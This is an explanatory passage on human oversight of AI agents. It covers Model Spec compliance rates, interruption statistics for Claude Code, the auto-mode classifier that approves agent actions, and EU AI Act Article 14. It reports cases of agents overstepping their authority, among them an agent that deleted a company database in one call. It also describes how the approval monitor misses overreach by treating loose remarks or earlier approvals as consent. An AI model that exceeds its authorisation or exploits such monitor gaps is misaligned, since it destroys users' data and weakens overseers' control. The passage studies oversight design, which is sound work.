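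That makes the agent's compliance important. OpenAI tested several models against the Model Spec as a whole and found compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests also covered matters such as tone, so these rates don't show how often a model exceeds its scope. But a written rule doesn't ensure the behaviour it describes. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a year after adopting its rule on scope, partly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authority. OpenAI's summary of the August 2026 Model Spec revision lists no change to the rule.

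Anthropic relies more on its models' discretion. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) generally favors good judgement over strict rules, because situations often arise that the rules were not written for. It describes the case for rules as stronger when mistakes would be very serious or when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough. A permanent deletion based on a vague instruction seems to meet both conditions.

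The constitution puts support for human oversight ahead of Claude's other priorities, but it defines that support narrowly. Claude should not actively undermine people with proper authority when they act as a check on it, such as when they tell it to stop an action. Under this rule, Claude should obey the manager's order to stop, but the manager still has to decide when to give it.

### Watching and interrupting

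People who use Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more. In its autonomy study, Anthropic compared users by the number of sessions they had completed:

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action run without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

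A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In the figures for automatic approval, newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. In the figures for interruptions, newer users had completed around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. New users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, and points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new users.

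Users' reasons for interrupting partly support both readings. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is what an overseer should do. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent or supply missing context in about 3% of turns.

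Other things could explain the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more intervention under any arrangement. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. The study doesn't establish how many interruptions prevented harm, or how much harm happened while nobody was watching.

The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

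Watching the agent takes the office manager 50 minutes, compared with five hours for approvals, and the agent never waits. But an interruption can't undo what the agent has already done, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in a single call. Bainbridge's research also suggests that people are bad at watching for 50 minutes in case something goes wrong. Watching works better for code, which developers can test and correct before anyone uses it, than for permanent deletions.

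### A second model as the approver

With automated approval, software reviews each risky action beforehand instead of a person. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate AI model decides whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without this check.

Anthropic explains that, under this check, anything the agent chooses to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who asks "can we fix this?" hasn't told the agent to fix anything.

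The second model bases its decision on the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the files and tables the agent has read, so in the database job it wouldn't see that some customers have service contracts. It might still block the deletion, because "clear the old customer records out" doesn't clearly authorise destroying several thousand of them. The agent could then archive the records or ask the manager. If the manager replied "yes, delete them" without thinking about contracts, the second model would probably allow the deletion.

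The check works in two stages. A quick first stage leans towards blocking, and the model reasons at length only about the actions that this stage flags. Anthropic's two samples, of 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 overreaching ones, show what the second stage changes:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

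At these rates, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 51 actions in a harmless job of 600, while the full check would block two or three. Anthropic accepted that the full check would miss more overreach in order to avoid most of those interruptions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check treated a loose remark or an earlier approval of a similar action as consent. The company tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects. It has since designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user has said, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

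The 17% is imprecise because it rests on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took the examples from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues measured a much higher miss rate.

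If the 17% figure is accurate and one action in 1,000 deserves a veto, the chance that at least one bad action gets through a job of 600 actions is about 10%, compared with 45% without any review and 40% with a reviewer who does no better than Anthropic's testers. This is a large improvement on inattentive approval, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

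Christiano's approval-directed agent, in which Arthur predicts what Hugh would think of each action, similarly allows each action to be judged without a person present. Christiano's agent makes the prediction itself, whereas Anthropic has a separate model judge the actions. The separate model doesn't automatically share the agent's misunderstandings, although two similar models may make some of the same mistakes.

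The two also judge actions by different standards. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate an action after long thought, and Hugh would then want to keep the service-contract customers. Anthropic's check determines whether the user's words permit the action, so it can enforce the manager's instruction but does little to help if the instruction was a mistake.

Christiano also wanted the system to consult a real person at random, even when its prediction seemed certain. Auto mode brings in a person when the agent decides to ask, or after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. An action that the check wrongly allows doesn't count towards either total, so the manager may never hear of it. Random reviews of allowed actions would uncover some of these mistakes, and although that would be too late for the current job, the findings could be used to improve the check.

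Automated approval became the usual arrangement within months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* first offered it as a research preview to customers on Team plans. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans, so the change now reaches people who have never written code. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. An office manager who uses one of these products without changing the settings will usually be delegating.

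### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess eligibility for public benefits. An agent that clears out a customer database probably isn't high-risk, but the same office would come under the Act if it used an agent to rank applicants.

The article requires providers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

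- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

For most high-risk systems, then, the duty is to ensure that a person can understand the system, intervene and stop it, but that person doesn't have to approve each action. A company could let an agent rank applicants without pausing for approval, as long as a suitable person could follow its work, reject a ranking and stop the agent.

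The one clear exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The lawmakers evidently chose to require approval of each decision only in this case because they thought a false match was especially dangerous.

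Anthropic's autonomy study similarly argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic benefits from this position because it sells agents that work for long periods without approval, but its users' habits and the testers' low catch rate support the position.

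Article 14 still requires more than a stop button. Automated approval alone can't satisfy it, because the overseers must be human. Approving a plan and then leaving wouldn't be enough either, because people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. If an agent rejected a thousand applicants in the time it takes to read one application, an employer would struggle to argue that a person with a stop button was overseeing it effectively, unless that person could also reverse the rejections before they took effect.

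The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.
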